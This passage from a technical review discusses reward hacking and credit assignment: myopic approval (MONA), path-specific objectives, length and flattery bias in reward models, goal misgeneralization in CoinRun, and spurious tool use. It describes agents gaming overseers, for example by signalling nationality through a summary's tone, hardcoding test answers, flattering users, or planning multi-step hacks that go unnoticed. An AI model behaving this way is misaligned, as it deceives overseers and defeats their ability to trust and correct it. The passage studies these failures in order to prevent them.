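| How the overseer scores an action | What training can reinforce |
|---|---|
| Predicts how it would help the overseer finish the task | Plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be to the agent | Plans whose value the overseer can see |
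| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | Also hacks that the forecaster expects to score well |
| Finishes the task from that point and uses the result | Also hacks that the overseer completes without noticing |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Also hacks that work in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in the real environment | Anything that ordinary training would reinforce |

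Replay, which was the most accurate way to measure causal credit in earlier sections, belongs near the bottom of this list.

The researchers tested a version of the fourth method on the loan task. A frozen copy of the model made the decision from the agent's summary, and its result served as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model responded to it. Cutting off later rewards didn't help, because the approval already contained the outcome.

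Developers may have to train a model to give the approval. Heath tried this in the camera task, using classifiers that predicted whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to hacking. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. These pilots ran for at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most had only one run. Heath warns that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

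### Misleading the overseer in one step

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could write a program that checked for each test's input and returned the expected answer. A chatbot can earn approval by agreeing with the user. If an agent explains why its action is a good idea, the overseer may understand the action better, but the agent could also use the explanation to mislead them.

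Farquhar, Varma and colleagues reply that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect. They recommend combining MONA with better tools for evaluating individual actions, and making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. If an agent breaks into a hidden library in one step and copies the answer in the next, MONA gives the break-in no credit for the later success. Training reinforces the break-in only if it earns immediate reward or approval. If a single long command did both, the reward for the copied answer would also reinforce the break-in. The researchers acknowledge that very capable systems might need steps so short that the limit on step size becomes a serious constraint.

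Even perfect oversight of each step doesn't guarantee safety. Each part of a long hack might look like the best available action, so the agent could carry out the hack without planning it. The paper also cites Richard Ngo's argument that an agent could pursue a long hack for its own reasons, even if training never rewarded one. MONA removes the reward for planning such hacks but doesn't remove the agent's ability to plan them.

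### Who decides which paths are permitted

Under decoupled approval and MONA, the overseer decides what to approve one action at a time. With path-specific objectives, designers decide in advance by drawing a causal graph and marking some of its variables as delicate. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables, and that beliefs are hard to observe even when everyone agrees they matter.

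They also call choosing what counts as delicate a complicated ethical decision. In their recommendation experiment, a system could earn credit for making users more loyal but not for changing their tastes. Someone who thinks habit-forming services exploit their users would mark loyalty as delicate too, and the same mathematics would then remove the system's incentive to increase it.

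## Spurious features in reward models and policies

When a reward model favours length, an agent can raise its score by padding its answers, without using a forbidden method or tampering with anything. If an answer scores 3 with padding and 1 without, the padding correctly earns a causal credit of +2, so developers have to repair the reward model rather than the credit calculation.

Correct credit assignment can produce a bad policy even when the reward is right. If a misleading cue always accompanied success in training, the policy may learn to follow the cue and fail when the cue no longer predicts success.

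### How length gets into a reward model

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person preferred one answer to the other. The model gives each answer a score $r$, and the difference between the scores determines the predicted choice:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

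Here $x$ is the prompt, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability of the recorded choices, so any feature that helps predict the choices gains weight. If people chose the longer answer 70% of the time, a model that could see only length would fit the data best by adding log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, to the longer answer's score. As with the engine log, more data of the same kind would only make this figure more precise.

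### Penalising a dependence on length

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem with a causal graph of four variables. $Z$ is the spurious factor, such as length, $T$ is the prompt and answer, $R$ is the true reward, and $L$ is the person's choice. $L$ depends on $R$, but a direct arrow from $Z$ to $L$ represents people's bias towards long answers. A good reward model should use only the part of $T$ that $Z$ doesn't affect.

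The paper calls this property counterfactual invariance:

$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

where $T(z)$ is what the prompt and answer would have been if the spurious factor had been $z$. Checking this directly requires the same answer at several lengths, and it is hard to cut a 100-word answer to 50 words without changing anything else. The method therefore enforces a weaker condition, that scores are statistically independent of length. It sorts answers into bins by length and minimises

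$$-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\bigr)\bigr] + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\bigl(p_m(r),\, p_{m'}(r)\bigr)$$

The first term is the usual loss, with $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. In the second term, $p_m(r)$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much two distributions differ, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

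In this graph, every invariant reward model satisfies the independence condition, but so do some models that are not invariant. Suppose a model gives these scores, and half the answers of each length are to maths questions:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Maths question | 0 | 1 |
| Chat question | 1 | 0 |

Half the short answers and half the long answers score 1, so the penalty is zero. But an agent could raise its score by padding its maths answers.

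The condition also depends on the graph's assumption that length is unrelated to quality. Suppose 80% of long answers and 20% of short ones are well researched. A perfect model that gave well-researched answers a reward of 1 and all others 0 would average 0.8 on long answers and 0.2 on short ones, and the penalty would push it away from these correct scores. The conditional version of the method applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers. If people always preferred the well-researched answer, the perfect model would give every preferred answer 1 and every rejected answer 0, so the penalty would be zero.

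Wang and colleagues measured the biases after training Llama-3 8B policies against each reward model. The table gives some of the results:

| Measure in the trained policy | Ordinary reward model | One penalty for all answers | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts where all 50 sampled answers contained a flattering phrase | 92.7% | 62.6% | 19.8% |
| Bias from mentions of price in Yelp reviews (0 is best) | 18.9 | 6.9 | 0.5 |
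| Bias from mentions of music in IMDB reviews (0 is best) | 13.5 | 9.5 | 2.9 |
| Accuracy on IMDB reviews that mention music | 74.0% | 88.4% | 55.7% |
| Effect of gender, race and age on decisions (lower is better) | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.084 |

In the flattery test, the phrase "Yes, you are right" appeared in 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. The user's suggested answer was always correct, so the phrase was true. The result shows that the method can stop a policy from using a phrase out of habit, but the test did not measure whether the policy would contradict a mistaken user.

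In the review tests, models classified reviews as positive or negative after training on data in which the researchers had linked one topic to positive reviews. The conditional penalty removed most of the bias, but on IMDB it left the policy little better than guessing. Some of the ordinary models also did poorly, and one was only 38% accurate, so part of the improvement may reflect failed training runs. In the length test, both versions won more comparisons than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

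### CausalRM

This method works only on features that developers have thought to name. CausalRM, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, introduced in January, tries to find irrelevant features by itself. A language model first converts the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, $h$. CausalRM then divides this information between 128 "causal" numbers, $z^c$, and 512 "non-causal" ones, $z^{nc}$. Several parts of the training shape the division:

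- **Reward head.** It calculates the score from $z^c$ alone and learns from people's choices.
- **Compression.** A penalty on each part discourages it from carrying more information than it needs.
- **Reconstruction.** A decoder has to rebuild $h$ from the two parts together, so information left out of $z^c$ has to go into $z^{nc}$.
- **Adversary.** A second head tries to predict people's choices from $z^{nc}$. Training reverses its learning signal before passing it back, so the network learns to remove whatever makes the prediction possible.

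This training can't guarantee that $z^c$ holds only causal features and $z^{nc}$ only non-causal ones, because it separates features that predict people's choices from features that don't. If people chose the longer answer 70% of the time, length would predict their choices. Including length in $z^c$ would then improve the reward head's predictions, and the adversary would help remove it from $z^{nc}$. Compression favors removing length from $z^c$, but it can remove a weak genuine sign of quality as easily as a spurious one.

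The evidence for CausalRM is therefore its test results. The table compares it with a standard reward model, before and after training a policy:

| Test | Standard reward model | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy, familiar maths sets | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy, new maths sets | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| Reward model's accuracy, new dialogue sets | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| Trained policy's accuracy, familiar maths sets | 67.8% | 74.0% |
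| Trained policy's accuracy, new maths sets | 83.1% | 89.6% |

Policies trained with GoalRM, the strongest competing reward model, came closer, scoring 72.5% and 88.5% on the two groups of maths problems. In dialogue, with a language model as judge, the CausalRM policy beat the standard one in 54.8% of comparisons, lost in 12.1% and tied in the rest.

Yang and colleagues tested length and flattery only in the reward models, while the policy tests measured general performance. CausalRM's average score varied little across answers of different lengths, with a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.09 for the method of Wang and colleagues and 0.12 for ODIN, an earlier method that scores length and quality separately. But this test compares different answers, so it could miss opposite biases that cancel out, as in the maths and chat example.

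To test for flattery, the researchers added a stock opening, "Sure, here is the response:", mostly to preferred answers in training and at random in testing. On familiar kinds of dialogue, CausalRM picked the better answer 70.6% of the time, compared with 67.1% for the method of Wang and colleagues and 59.2% for a standard model. The opening is unrelated to agreeing with the user, so this test too measures reliance on a phrase more than flattery.

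### When one bias replaces another

A reward model can pass such tests and still fail once a policy trains against it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted up to 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. Each setting had four runs:

| | No length penalty | Largest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
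| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, which suggests that the penalty caused the harm.

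A likely reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words, and reward models already tend to penalize it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five reward models became 22.6% less accurate on average when the correct answer included an expression of uncertainty. A length penalty also rewards the policy for leaving such expressions out.

Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can separate a successful repair from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects. This holds even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. The standard training objective penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and its best solution is

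$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of that penalty. The trained policy depends on which answers the starting policy tends to write, and a fixed test set need not contain them. In the proof, the same repaired reward model succeeds with one starting policy and fails with another, while every test score stays the same.

The researchers also tested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all prompts together, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy chooses between answers to the same prompt, and in that comparison the four strongest models, after the correction, gave higher scores to shorter answers on one benchmark and to longer ones on another. When the models were used to pick the best of several answers, quality fell significantly for two of the five.

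The paper reviewed 30 published repairs and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another. Five lowered quality in at least one setting. Twelve, including the method of Wang and colleagues, improved quality in a policy's own answers, but their evaluations did not track enough other biases. The effect of the remaining 13 on quality was unclear. The paper recommends testing a repair with at least two starting policies and measuring length, confidence and flattery in the answers they produce.

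Fein and colleagues found that attempts to remove length bias can reverse it. They gave each reward model a wrong answer, a short correct answer and a long correct answer to school maths problems. An older model favoured the long correct answer, while several newer ones penalised it so heavily that they more often preferred the wrong answer.

Flattery was harder to remove than length bias. The models sided with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they could answer alone. The researchers reduced length bias by finding the direction in a model's internal numbers that represented length and subtracting it. Doing the same for agreement reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, but always with a drawback, such as less agreement with right ones.

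### When a longer answer is better

Removing all influence of length or format would remove some real information about quality, because a proof may need two pages and a list of steps may be easier to follow than a paragraph. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment that balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the training data. On one dataset, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing.

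Repairs differ in how they treat useful length:

- **Hold correctness fixed.** Fein and colleagues count length as a bias only if it changes how often a model picks a correct answer over a wrong one. This works for maths, where one can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to advice or essays.
- **Let the value of length depend on the prompt.** A method called ALBM scores length separately and learns how much it should count for each prompt. A judge preferred its policy to the ordinary one by 37% to 28%, although its answers were shorter.
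- **Mix up prompts and answers.** RRM adds training examples that pair prompts with answers to other prompts, which makes features unrelated to the prompt less useful. It raised one measure of answer quality, adjusted for length, from 33.5% to 52.5%. But the reward model's accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.
- **Ask a language model what matters.** CROME uses a language model to list what makes an answer good and builds training examples from the list. It raised a similar measure from 52.4% to 59.9%, but the result depends on that model's judgement.

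Wang and colleagues' penalty applies even to prompts that need long answers, although developers can weaken it. CausalRM can keep information about length where it helps predict people's choices, whether the link reflects quality or bias.

### The right action for the wrong reason

Even a flawless reward may not determine what a policy learns to pursue. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 points for reaching it. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), found that a trained agent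 got the coin in 59.1% of such levels, only slightly more than the 55.5% for a script that always moved right.

The credit assignment was correct. In every training level, moving right caused the agent to reach the coin, and a replay in which it stood still would have earned no reward. A policy that heads for the coin and one that heads for the right-hand end would take the same actions in those levels and receive the same returns and the same credit for every step, so no credit method could favour one over the other. Which one the agent learns depends on which is easier for its network to learn.

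In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training rewards had been consistent with pursuing either the colour or the shape.

### Moving the coin

Credit methods change the agent's action but not the level. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, a policy that seeks the coin and a policy that heads right act the same way and earn the same reward, so developers have to change the level to tell them apart. Moving the coin at random breaks the correlation between the coin and the right-hand end, for the same reason that randomising an agent's choices helps with logged data.

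A little variation in training can make an agent rely less on a spurious feature. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when it was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin at varying positions in the last fifth of a level learned to find it anywhere.

But the signal from rare levels is weak. If 2% of levels are altered and an agent that always runs right gets the coin by accident in 55% of those, its average score is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5.5 = 9.91, compared with 10 for an agent that pursues the coin. More precise credit assignment could make that difference easier to detect during training, but only if the training set includes altered levels.

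Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proposed choosing training levels by regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible return in a level:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. A second program searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret in levels where the coin has moved, so it trains on such levels more often until it learns to pursue the coin.

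The paper proves that this works in the ideal case. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore in any later mixture of levels. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because if returns are between 0 and 1 and revealing levels make up only 1% of training, a policy with the wrong goal can come within 0.01 of the best average return.

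The researchers tested this with a simulated mouse whose cheese was usually in one corner of a maze. Random variation taught the mouse to look for the cheese only when about 10% of training levels had it elsewhere, while all the regret-based methods succeeded when just 1% did. The most flexible method, given exact regrets, worked in all three test games even when the intended goal and the shortcut differed in only one level in 100,000.

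In practice, developers have to estimate regret. In a harder game with keys and chests, the same method did worse than random variation when it estimated the best possible return from the agent's own attempts, which rarely went well in the revealing levels. The approach also works only if developers can create such levels and the reward is correct in them. A reward model biased towards length would not meet the second requirement.

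### Misleading cues for language models

Language models show the same failure. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) points out that a shortcut and a sound argument can reach the same correct answer, so rewarding the answer often gives them equal credit. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions where the correct answer was option A. The reward was accurate, but the models learned to choose by position. Further training without this pattern reversed this, though unevenly.

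In September 2026, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, reported an experiment with agents that could search the web or run Python code. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems, and added an irrelevant cue to every factual question. They then gave the agent maths problems with and without the cue. The table shows how much the cue increased the share of problems where the agent searched the web, in percentage points:

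| Cue | DeepMath (harder problems) | GSM8K (school problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to put the answer inside tags | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| Label resembling a web-index entry | +19.9 | +39.2 |
| Tag reading "reference" | +7.7 | +20.1 |

For agents trained without cues, the increase was at most 1.8 points. As in CoinRun, assigning credit correctly would not have prevented the habit, because searching did help with the factual questions, all of which carried the cue, and no maths problem in training had it.

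Checking only the final answers could miss the problem. With the web-index label, the agent searched on 40% of the school problems, but its accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 84.4% without the label. It could ignore the search results and still answer correctly.

Varying the training data helped here too. With the instruction about tags, the habit was strong when at least 80% of the cued questions were factual, but it almost disappeared at 70%. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

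Programming cues attached to the maths problems did not make the agent run code on factual questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents pick up such shortcuts only for tools they have learned to use well, since this agent improved at factual questions but not at maths. If so, more capable agents would be more vulnerable, but search was the only tool this agent learned to use well. The cue's meaning also mattered, because programming cues attached to factual questions increased searches by at most 3.5 points.

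The researchers removed the habit by changing the reward. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost half a point for each unnecessary one. This penalty gave the agent information that the original reward lacked. The cues then increased searches by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy did not fall.
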